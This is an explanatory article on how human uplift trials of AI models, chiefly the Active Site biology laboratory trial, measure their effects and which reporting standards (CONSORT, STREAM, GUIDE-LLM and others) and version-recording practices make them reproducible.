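# Reproducibility standards for publishing human-subject experiments on AI model capabilities

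## What a human uplift experiment measures and what it means to repeat one

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance, compared with people who lack access. Researchers have run such studies on software developers, law students, and people with almost no laboratory training who had to do molecular biology. Most are randomised controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs.

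The more common way to test an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers on its own. By early 2025, benchmark results in biology were no longer reassuring. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. That score did not show whether a beginner could use the same model to get an experiment to work, which had to be tested with beginners in a laboratory.

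In an experiment, uplift can be positive, zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed practitioners for the research institute RAND, call the term a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* because some uplift studies find no improvement. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, RAND has counted any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK government's AI institute has meant help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between model versions.

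### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production (with a harmless virus) and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production together represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose completion of all three as the primary outcome, the result by which they would judge the trial.

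An independent statistician used a program to randomly assign 77 people to one arm, or group, of the trial and 76 to the other. The program made separate draws for the morning and afternoon sessions so that both arms would have enough bench space. The AI arm could use the internet and current models from three companies. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or better with computers, and either trait could help them in a laboratory even if the AI didn't. Random assignment spreads such traits about equally across both arms, including traits that nobody measured. Any gap between the arms that is too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to AI access.

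That logic holds only if the arms stay intact. In this trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in their randomly assigned arms and counted anyone who left without finishing as not finishing. Trial researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. If these people had been dropped, and struggling participants had given up more often without AI, the remaining control participants would have been unusually able and the AI would have looked less useful than it was. The drawback of keeping everyone is that the result describes the effect of having access to AI, which some people in the AI arm hardly used.

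Four of the 77 people in the AI arm and five of the 76 in the control group completed the core workflow. The success rates for individual tasks, which Active Site published in its summary, followed a different pattern.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
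| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row of the table made the news, but it is the least certain. So few participants finished that one or two lucky ones could change the result, as Active Site points out. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

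The difference between the arms was not statistically significant on any single task when the researchers counted every participant. Still, the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues found it ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though the organisation's summary gives 16 of 17. These results suggest that mid-2025 AI probably did not have a very large effect on these novices, but a modest benefit remains quite possible.

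### Uplift depends on five things

Imagine two outcomes for every participant: Y₁, what the person would achieve with the AI system, and Y₀, what the same person would achieve without it. Nobody can observe both. Random assignment gets round this by letting the average of one arm stand in for Y₁ and the average of the other for Y₀. Uplift is the difference between the averages:

uplift = average of Y₁ − average of Y₀

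When the outcome is success or failure, the average is the share of participants who succeed. For the core workflow in the Active Site trial, the estimate is 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points. Researchers often publish the ratio instead, but a ratio alone can mislead because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both doublings.

Neither average belongs to the model. Both come out of a particular experiment, and a fuller way to write the quantity is

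uplift (AI configuration, participants, tasks, control condition, date)

where the AI configuration means everything that determines what participants get from the AI. Change any item in the brackets and the uplift may change.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but on tasks done at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This does not contradict the ratio of 0.79 from the laboratory, because nobody should expect a result from computer tasks to hold for laboratory work. The studies also differed in other ways, so the gap between the ratios does not measure the effect of the task alone.

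Participants matter because how much an AI system helps depends on how well people can use it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. One practitioner from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that they expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but that the same person might succeed with the same model after six months of learning.

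Uplift is measured relative to the control condition, which varies between studies. Some give control participants a search engine, and others give them a human expert to consult. A university researcher in the same interviews gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before it arrived. Copilot would probably look more impressive compared with a plain text editor than with the tools programmers already had.

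In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The researchers expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

The date adds information even when the other four are recorded, because nobody records them completely. From one year to the next, people get used to AI, and AI-written answers spread through the ordinary internet that a control group relies on. Another interviewee of Paskov and colleagues said that if a study were rerun with the same group six months later, the participants would know AI better and would perform differently.

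A published percentage means little unless the reader knows the models, participants, tasks, comparison condition and time period behind it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly treats a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. The Active Site figure of −1.4 points, for example, applies to mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers off, novices with four hours of training in using AI, three core laboratory tasks, a comparison with internet access but no AI tools, and the summer of 2025.

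### The model and the system around it

Of the five, the AI configuration is the easiest to describe too briefly, because people tend to give only a product name. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters, so two people who both "used GPT-5" may have had quite different help.

The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. In the initial, large-scale stage, the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how it follows instructions, reasons and refuses requests. Post-training can greatly change a model's usefulness without more large-scale training, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from it. Two versions of a model can therefore share their initial training but respond very differently to the same question from a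 beginner.

Other parts are outside the weights. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory or the ability to work in several steps. For example, it can let a model search a database, run a calculation and check the answer before replying. A safety classifier is a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. A company can switch one on overnight without changing the model.

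Classifiers and scaffolding can both change an uplift estimate substantially. A trial with classifiers off comes closer to measuring how much the model's knowledge helps a novice, whereas a trial with them on measures how much help the company's customers can get, which could be close to none on dangerous topics. One estimate therefore can't substitute for the other. Scaffolding would tend to raise the estimate, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate what novices could do with extra tools built on top of the models.

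### Three meanings of "repeating" a study

People can mean any of several things when they say that a study "replicates". The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes these meanings and reports how often each kind of check succeeded in SCORE, a programme that examined social and behavioural research published between 2009 and 2018.

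Reproducibility means that the same data and the same analysis give the same result. Hong and colleagues have made their analysis code public, but readers hardly need it to reproduce the headline result. They can enter the counts (four successes out of 77, five out of 76) into a statistics package and run a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives P = 0.759. That is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI arm if AI made no difference. Many papers do not meet this basic standard. SCORE researchers could precisely reproduce only 54% of the 143 papers they tested.

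Robustness means that the same data give the same conclusion under other defensible analyses. The cell culture result is not robust in this sense. When all participants are included, the AI arm's advantage has a P value of 0.059, just above the customary cut-off of 0.05. When only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions are included, the success rates are 79.7% in the AI arm and 62.5% in the other arm, and P falls to 0.025. Hong and colleagues had planned both analyses and had made the first their main one. A reader who saw only the second would conclude that the effect was significant.

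A reanalysis can also keep the main result but change its explanation. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI arm completed a planning step in the cloning task, and 12 of them succeeded at the task, which suggested that most people failed because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and concluded that only 29 had reached the bench with a plan that could have worked. This raises the success rate after planning from 21% to 41%, so bad advice from the models may explain many of the failures. They concede that some of the people with unworkable plans might have failed anyway. In SCORE, where several analysts reanalyzed each of 100 papers, 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, although 74% reached the same conclusion.

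A finding is replicable if new data on the same question give a consistent result. To replicate the Active Site trial, another team would have to recruit new novices, set them the same tasks, give one arm the same mid-2025 models, and check whether its completion rate was again close to that of a comparable control arm. In SCORE, 49% of 164 replications succeeded, and the effects in the new data were on average less than half the original size. Those rates are a reason for caution about published findings in general, but they come from other fields and predate current AI systems, so they can't be used to forecast how uplift trials would replicate.

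Replication works differently for uplift studies than for most social science because the AI configuration and the date are part of the research question. A trial with 2027 models would measure a different uplift, so it could neither confirm nor refute the 2025 result, whether it found that AI triples the completion rate or makes no difference. Active Site describes its own trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials.

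### Why a new model needs new people

A benchmark avoids most of this trouble. When a new model comes out, a tester can run it on the same questions and compare the scores, because the questions, unlike human participants, do not change between tests.

A researcher who had faced requests to try other models told Paskov and colleagues that an uplift trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The 153 people in the Active Site trial have now spent eight weeks practising cell culture and cloning, so they are no longer novices, and testing a newer model on them would mix up what the model adds with what they remember. Recruiting new people for the AI arm alone wouldn't work either, because the control group's results would date from the earlier trial.

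The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's post for METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Time and skilled staff are scarcer than money, since a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Benchmarks can also be expensive. One well-known biology benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million, and models tend to outgrow a benchmark within months. The post proposes running a large trial about twice a year, with several models in it, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on each release in between. That seems sensible for models that a company can still restrict after release, but it helps little with open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download and keep.

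### Who relies on the results

Developers use uplift studies to help decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. Regulators have begun to expect them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to evaluate their models for each systemic risk they identify. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies among the methods for doing this, along with benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

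Forecasters also use uplift results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the Active Site results and each other's forecasts. They also thought that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. When one uplift figure can affect risk estimates this much, the conditions that produced it are worth knowing.

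People outside a study often cannot know its details. The best evidence on this comes from the RAND interviews. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had experience running human uplift studies on language models, and 16 agreed to talk. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology. All but one were randomised trials, with samples from under 20 people to nearly 5,000 and a median of 110. Nine were published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect the other three to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

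The revised version of May 2026 groups the practitioners' difficulties into nine challenges, including documentation. One interviewee said of model cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, "It's often very difficult to know what was actually done." The interviewee could not tell from model cards whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a long planning exercise.

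This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how many model cards fall short. The sample also leans heavily towards American researchers outside industry. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues tried repeatedly to recruit more, so the people who write model cards had little chance to respond. But the missing details are basic. A reader who doesn't know how long participants had, or what kind of test they took, cannot describe even the tasks or tell whether a later study measured the same thing.

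## Choosing a reporting standard

A reporting standard is a list of details that authors agree to state when they publish a study. If the companies behind the model cards in the RAND interviews had followed one, readers would probably know whether participants had a day or a week. No existing standard fully covers human uplift studies. Medical researchers have checklists for randomised trials, AI evaluators have one for benchmarks, and behavioural scientists have one for studies that use language models. A newer framework deals specifically with uplift trials, but it has gaps and is still untested. A team publishing an uplift study therefore has to combine several standards.

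Following a reporting standard improves the description of a study but doesn't necessarily improve the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a company's report can meet all of its criteria even if the company's tests and risk judgements are badly flawed, as long as outsiders get enough information to see the flaws.

### Checklists from clinical trials

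CONSORT is a widely used checklist for publishing the results of a randomised trial. SPIRIT is its counterpart for the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial begins. New versions of both came out in 2025. Under CONSORT, authors describe the trial's design, conduct and results, and include a flow diagram that accounts for every participant from random assignment to analysis. Hong and colleagues state that the Active Site trial satisfies CONSORT 2025, and their diagram accounts for all 153 participants.

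Most of this suits an uplift study without changes. Readers of a drug trial or an AI trial need to know how the randomisation worked, who knew which arm a participant was in, and which outcome the researchers chose in advance. The big difference is the treatment. Unlike a pill, an AI system can change partway through a trial if the company updates it, and the help a person gets from it depends on what that person types.

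Two extensions from 2020, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, deal with some of this. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on matters such as the algorithm's version, the origin of its training data, the update policy and how people interacted with the system. SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol, where researchers specify the AI system's intended use, input data and interface, and how they will handle updates. Uplift researchers should borrow the item on updates even if they ignore the rest, because new models can come out during a long trial. Participants in Active Site's AI arm received two new models partway through.

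The extensions assume a medical setting in which the AI stays the same, the outcomes are clinical and a regulator oversees the work. Some items make little sense elsewhere. For example, the maker of a tool for reading X-rays knows which scans the tool was trained on, but a university team testing a commercial chatbot usually can't find out what data it was trained on.

### The 33 guidelines for AI trials

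*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, is the only one of these standards that is mainly about uplift trials. Its 33 guidelines run from the choice of control condition to the disclosure of funding, and each comes with practical steps and a rationale. They rest on five principles:

- Construct validity is about whether the outcome captures the ability that the researchers care about. Someone who measured writing quality by word count would end up rewarding an AI system for being wordy.
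- Internal validity is about whether AI access caused the difference between the arms. Control participants who secretly use AI weaken that conclusion, and so does a model update halfway through the study.
- External validity is about which other people, tasks, settings and AI systems the result applies to.
- Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the numbers support the conclusion. A team that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups at the customary 0.05 cut-off should expect two or three false positives even if AI makes no difference (the framework proposes a stricter 0.005 for new causal claims).
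- Transparency, repeatability and verification are about whether outsiders can see what the researchers did, repeat it and check it.

The first four come from a textbook framework that social scientists have used for decades, and the fifth comes from open-science guidelines for journals. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A perfectly randomised trial with a poorly chosen outcome gives what the paper calls "a credible answer to the wrong question."

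The fifth principle has four levels. At Level 1 (disclosure), researchers state whether and how they followed each open-science practice, such as pre-registration. They can meet this level without following a practice, as long as they say so. At Level 2 (sharing), they deposit their data, code and materials for others to use. At Level 3 (verification), an independent party such as a journal or an auditor confirms that the materials are complete, that the code runs and produces the published numbers, and that the registration predates the data. These checks matter because about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. Level 4 (repeatability) covers reproducibility, robustness and replicability. The framework treats these as separate kinds of evidence because a study's success on one is almost uncorrelated with its success on the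 others.

The levels are meant to match the strength of a causal claim to the amount of checking behind it. Researchers at Level 1 should write cautiously, and those whose work has survived independent checks can be firmer. This is a problem for biology trials, because a careful team may be unable to share dangerous material. Under the framework, studies that withhold material for privacy or commercial confidentiality should make weaker claims, but there is no procedure for showing that material to anyone outside the team.

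### A template for claims

For an author with a draft already written, the most useful part of the framework is probably its template for a well-scoped claim. The claim should fit into one sentence that gives the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with a confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison condition and the study period. The sentence ends by marking where further evidence is necessary. For the Active Site trial it could read:

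In an eight-week study from June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. One group was assigned internet access alone, and the other was also assigned mid-2025 AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Assignment to the group with AI models changed the rate of completing all three tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). Applying this result to other models, people, tasks or settings would require more evidence.

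The interval follows from the trial's counts by Newcombe's method, a standard formula for the difference between two proportions.

This sentence is clumsy but hard to misread. The trial's abstract concludes more smoothly that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures." It gives both completion rates but no interval for the difference, so someone who read only the abstract might not guess that the data are compatible with a rise of almost seven points. The framework's reviewers' guide treats a claim that doesn't fit the template as a probable sign of overreach, which seems a fair test here.

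The template also has a weakness. It lets authors describe AI access in as little detail as they like, so "access to ChatGPT" would be enough.

None of the 33 guidelines deals specifically with keeping the model version constant during a study or reporting it afterwards. The closest are Guideline 19, which calls for naming the AI tool in the title; Guideline 22, which covers sharing the prompts; and Guideline 29, which includes a check on whether changes to the AI system during the study affected the results. Elsewhere in the paper, the discussion of internal validity recommends "pinning" the model, which means keeping participants on one fixed version. An appendix on what researchers may conclude includes the model, version, settings and prompts in its sample wording for Level 1. Another appendix, on threats to validity, describes silent updates and papers that omit the version.

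A team could therefore follow all 33 guidelines without recording which model version it tested. The guidelines cover the version only indirectly, through Guideline 4, which has researchers attach a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist, and CONSORT-AI includes the version. The omission is odd because the paper criticises earlier standards for neglecting versioning and says in its limitations section that its own guidelines address it. A 34th guideline requiring researchers to report the version would easily fix this.

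### STREAM and its advice on uplift studies

STREAM, published in August 2025, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in the reports that companies publish about their models. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the model and the effort to get its best performance, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and the company's interpretation of the results. Graders give one point for each criterion that a report satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and zero otherwise. They may count only what is in the report itself, not details in a separate paper.

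Some of the criteria would work unchanged for an uplift trial. To get full credit for the model version, a company must identify each version it tested and, if it didn't test the one it released, estimate how much their capabilities differed. It must also list the safeguards that were on during testing, describe any attempts to bypass them, and state what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong. Other criteria, such as the number of questions or the accuracy of an automated grader, matter much less in a trial where participants spend eight weeks growing cells.

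*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes STREAM as explicitly excluding uplift trials, which is a little too strong. McCaslin and colleagues warn that version 1 is not sufficient for such trials, but they expect many of its criteria to matter there. They also interviewed several people who had run uplift studies and put provisional advice in an appendix:

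- On tasks, evaluators should explain how they designed the task, why they chose their measurements and whether they consulted experts in the field. They should also flag limitations. A harmless virus, for example, may be an imperfect stand-in for a dangerous one.
- On participants, they should define terms such as "novice", describe recruitment, and give people's ages, education and relevant experience. They should also be clear about which effects the sample was too small to detect. Companies that test their own employees may end up with people who have more technical skill than most attackers.
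- On the control group, they should describe how they prevented and monitored forbidden AI use, and any notable breaches. Laboratories add a hazard of their own, because one careless person can contaminate shared equipment and ruin other people's samples.
- On the AI system, they should name the models and state whether safeguards were on and whether participants had extra tools. They should also describe participants' earlier experience with AI and any training in it. If only the AI arm gets training, it may pick up some biology along the way and inflate the apparent effect.

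This part of STREAM lists roughly what an uplift report most often needs but a clinical checklist leaves out. It is much less developed than the rest of STREAM, with no scoring or example answers, and for statistics it mostly refers readers to CONSORT, SPIRIT and ICH E9 (statistical guidance for drug trials).

STREAM also has a rule for dangerous or confidential details. A company may leave them out of its public report without losing marks if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and if that party provides a statement about them, called an attestation. The rule is easy to apply to uplift studies because uplift teams face the same difficulty with such details as benchmark teams.

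### Human baselines

Researchers often compare a model's benchmark score with a human baseline, the score people get on the same test. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that claims of "super-human" performance often rest on poor comparisons. They used measurement research to build a reporting checklist, reviewed 115 human baselines against it, and found shortcomings in existing methods.

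*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI on images. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the human participants. The RAND interviewee complained about the same missing detail, but the audit can't show how often uplift studies omit it because it covered only benchmark reports.

The checklist by Wei and colleagues is for baseline studies, which compare people's performance with the model's and so address a different question from uplift studies. It is most useful to researchers who also run the model alone on their tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of computer-based biology, and want to compare its scores with people's.

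### GUIDE-LLM

CONSORT's thin coverage of the AI system is the gap that GUIDE-LLM fills best. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present it as a minimum standard of 14 items. Five describe the model:

- its name, provider, size, exact version and date of access
- the route by which researchers reached it, such as a website or an API (a connection for software)
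- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- any customisation
- whether it remembered earlier sessions.

Two more items cover the exact prompts and any standing instructions. The rest cover the AI's purpose, human oversight, personal data, code, competing interests and checks on the output.

This level of detail matters. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that one model can have several dated versions, and that the same model can behave differently on a website and through an API because the hidden instructions and safety layers differ.

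*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) illustrates the checklist's use in an experiment with human participants. According to its completed checklist, participants in every condition talked to language models that played a role, and some conditions added an AI coach that gave feedback. A reader who knew only that the trial tested AI coaching might have assumed that the other participants used no AI.

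The checklist came out of a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts rates proposals over several rounds and sees revisions in between. The organisers started with 29 candidate items and kept those that won more than two-thirds of the final votes. Two changes made along the way are unfortunate for uplift research. The first made conversation transcripts optional, which is reasonable when a researcher writes one prompt and runs it a thousand times. In an uplift trial, however, the participants write the prompts (an average of 23 a day each in Active Site's AI arm), and only the transcripts show what help they got. The second change merged a separate item on safety layers and moderation into the general item on customisation, where authors can easily overlook it.

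GUIDE-LLM has no items on randomisation, the control group or participant recruitment, so it can't serve as the main standard for a trial.

### A workable combination

The table leaves out the human baseline checklist, which serves a different comparison.

| What to report | CONSORT and SPIRIT, with AI extensions | 33 guidelines | STREAM, with its appendix | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI configuration | Version and updates | Tool and prompts, no guideline on version | Version, safeguards and tools | Version, settings, prompts and memory |
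| Participants | Yes | Yes, including AI literacy | Provisional advice | No |
| Control group | Yes | Yes, including contamination | Provisional advice | No |
| Tasks | Mainly outcomes | Outcomes, scoring and piloting | Provisional advice | No |
| Analysis | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | For uplift studies, mainly sample size | Code and processing of AI output |
| Withheld details | No procedure | No procedure | Independent attestation | Redaction |

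Researchers should base the published report on CONSORT 2025 and the protocol on SPIRIT 2025. Both standards cover the trial itself, and reviewers from other fields already know them. For the AI configuration, researchers should add GUIDE-LLM, treat transcripts as a core item and include a separate line on which safeguards were on. They can then use STREAM's appendix for the remaining items, especially the definition of a novice, AI training and contamination. If they have to withhold something, they should follow STREAM's rule on attestation.

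The 33 guidelines are more useful before a trial than after, because many concern decisions that a team can't change once participants have started, such as whether to measure AI literacy before randomisation. A team could work through the guidelines while planning, then include only two things from the framework in the paper: a main claim that fits the template and a plain statement of which open-science practices it followed.

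Researchers who study programmers can also use the CONSORT-inspired checklist in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes another checklist, VERSIO-AI, for researchers to merge into whichever framework suits the type of evaluation.

### The burden, and whether checklists work

Even this combination is a lot of paperwork for a small team. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams may find its demands challenging, but rejects a lighter version because the guidelines depend on one another. For example, pre-registration gives weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't later disclose their outcomes. The paper favors making full compliance easier with templates, sample-size calculators and training, and expects adoption to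 take years.

The argument is persuasive about running a study but much less so about reporting one. A team that could afford only 40 participants can't enlarge its sample when it writes up the study, but it can state the sample size and the effects it would have missed in a sentence or two. The framework is also not consistently all-or-nothing. Elsewhere it suggests that institutions could make individual guidelines, such as pre-registration, mandatory as the field matures.

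The other standards are designed to take less work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept their checklist short partly in response to the complaint that checklists encourage box-ticking. They defend having one because the manuscripts they review often omit even the exact model version. A few more pages would add little work to a trial as expensive as Active Site's. Two students running a short online study could reasonably begin with CONSORT and the seven GUIDE-LLM items on the model and its prompts.

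It is harder to tell whether the checklists improve reports. The 33 guidelines have had no pilot and no systematic review by other researchers. The paper lists designing studies and judging existing ones among the framework's main uses, but it recommends doing the pilot and review first.

Advocates of reporting standards often cite medicine. McCaslin and colleagues say clinical medicine benefited from CONSORT, but they give no measurements. *Principles and Guidelines* lists poor documentation of how researchers assigned participants to arms as a common failing under CONSORT, so a well-known checklist evidently doesn't guarantee complete reports. These papers come closest to measuring a benefit in social and behavioural science, where journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results. But those journals may also differ from others in other ways, and an editor's requirement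 is stronger than a form that authors fill in voluntarily.

STREAM is too new to settle the matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three developers' reports differed noticeably from the STREAM criteria, but those reports came out before the standard did. Researchers could run a direct test with few resources by giving outsiders some uplift reports written with a checklist and some written without, then counting how many basic questions about each trial they could answer.

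## Recording the AI system that participants used

A team has to describe the AI system whichever checklist it follows. The company that runs the system can change several parts of its configuration without notice, and participants can change others from a menu. Most of these details are easy to collect during a study but very hard to reconstruct a year later.

### Why a product name is not a version

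A version identifier refers to one fixed set of weights, while a product name refers to whatever the company currently offers under that name. The company can give a model more post-training and keep the name. It can also send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a slower one, so "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" doesn't identify which model answered a particular question. The company can also change its filters without changing the model.

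*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in literature reviews, separates these changes into two levels. Major model updates come with an announcement and a version number, which researchers can cite. The other level covers safety filters, hidden instructions, uploaded-file processing, usage limits and the interface, which *GUEST* warns can change daily or even hourly without public notice.

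*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised account of the RAND interviews, describes a researcher whose team had this problem. The team began designing an experiment when public models could run code and install Python tools. It later saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier snapshot. It is unclear whether any participants had started by then. The researcher blamed a model update, but a new filter could have caused the same refusals without any change to the weights, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart.

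This is one person's recollection, and Kitchenham and colleagues give no measurements of how often unannounced changes happen or how much they matter. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* warns, citing earlier research, that unannounced changes to commercial systems alter their outputs over time. A team cannot estimate from this evidence how likely its own study is to be affected.

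A team can check whether the system has changed by testing it. Every morning, a researcher could send the same 20 questions through an ordinary study account, five times each, and save the answers. Some of the questions should be close to the topics that the company's filters block. Individual answers will vary by chance, but if refusals jump from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100 and stay there, something has probably changed. Using several accounts would be sensible because companies often release updates to some users before others.

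Vague model names cause problems even when the model itself doesn't change. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of AI evaluation papers that proposed the VERSIO-AI checklist, classed 810 papers from 2025 as testing GPT-3.5 or an older model. Only 174 of them used the name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", so the auditors had to assume a version. Their main result was that, on an index of AI capability, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. When they instead guessed the version of "ChatGPT" from the date, the gap fell to 9.01 points.

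### Version, dates and access route

Researchers should record the most exact identifier the developer provides for every model that participants could use. For example, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) name gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 in the methods section of *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*. The date identifies the snapshot. A label such as "gpt-3.5" is too broad, and Korn and colleagues did not count it as a version when they checked other papers. The safest source for the identifier is the data that the system returns with each answer, because a company's website may describe a model that some accounts don't have yet.

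The record also needs the first and last dates of access. If someone later learns that the company changed a filter on a certain day, the dates show whether the change could have affected the study. Some companies also return a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the setup behind an answer. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommends saving it but notes that OpenAI's fingerprint only reveals that something has changed, so researchers can't use it to restore the old setup.

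The access route is either an app, such as a chat website, or an API. An API usually lets researchers choose a snapshot and control the settings, whereas an app comes with the company's own instructions, tools and filters. The same guidelines give the example of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which use the same underlying models but produce substantially different outputs because Copilot automatically adds material from the user's project. A common mistake is to pilot the tasks through an API and then give participants the app. For an app, the record should include the subscription plan, the country and the type of device, because features can vary with each.

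### Settings, instructions and memory

Reasoning effort is how much work a model does on a problem before it answers. More effort often improves answers to hard questions but takes longer, and a participant with four hours in a laboratory may not want to wait. Many apps let users choose the effort level, so the team should record the default, whether participants could change it, and how often they did.

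The record should list sampling settings such as temperature even if the team left them at their defaults, because defaults may change later, as the software engineering guidelines point out. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers less random but doesn't guarantee identical ones. Tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic can change an answer, and some models don't always route the same text the same way internally. A temperature of zero can also make answers repetitive and worse. An uplift team usually has little reason to choose it, since ordinary users get the default.

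A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. An instruction such as "Explain each step to a beginner" could help a novice a great deal. Small differences also matter. The guidelines cite research in which the formatting of a prompt alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Although this is an extreme case, it is a good reason for the team to publish its own instructions word for word. The team usually cannot see the company's hidden instructions, and it should say so in the record.

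Memory lets an app carry information from one conversation to the next. In a trial that lasts weeks, an app with memory might use the fact that a participant's cells died on Tuesday in later conversations, without the participant having to mention it again. Memory causes a bigger problem when participants share an account, because one person's discoveries can turn up in the app's answers to another. Researchers should record whether memory was on, whether anyone cleared it, and whether each participant had a separate account.

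### Tools and scaffolding

Search, code and image tools each change the help a person gets. With search, the answers depend partly on what was on the web that week. A model that can run code can check a calculation before a beginner relies on it. Image upload lets a participant show the model a photograph of something they don't have the words to describe. Many people never use the tools available to them, so recording availability alone is not enough. Usage counts are better, but they need careful interpretation.

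In the Active Site trial, 60% of participants in the AI arm uploaded images for analysis. Hong and colleagues could count uploads only for OpenAI and Google models, because the data from Claude did not include files. Participants who uploaded images only to Claude would be counted as having uploaded none, so the true share may be higher.

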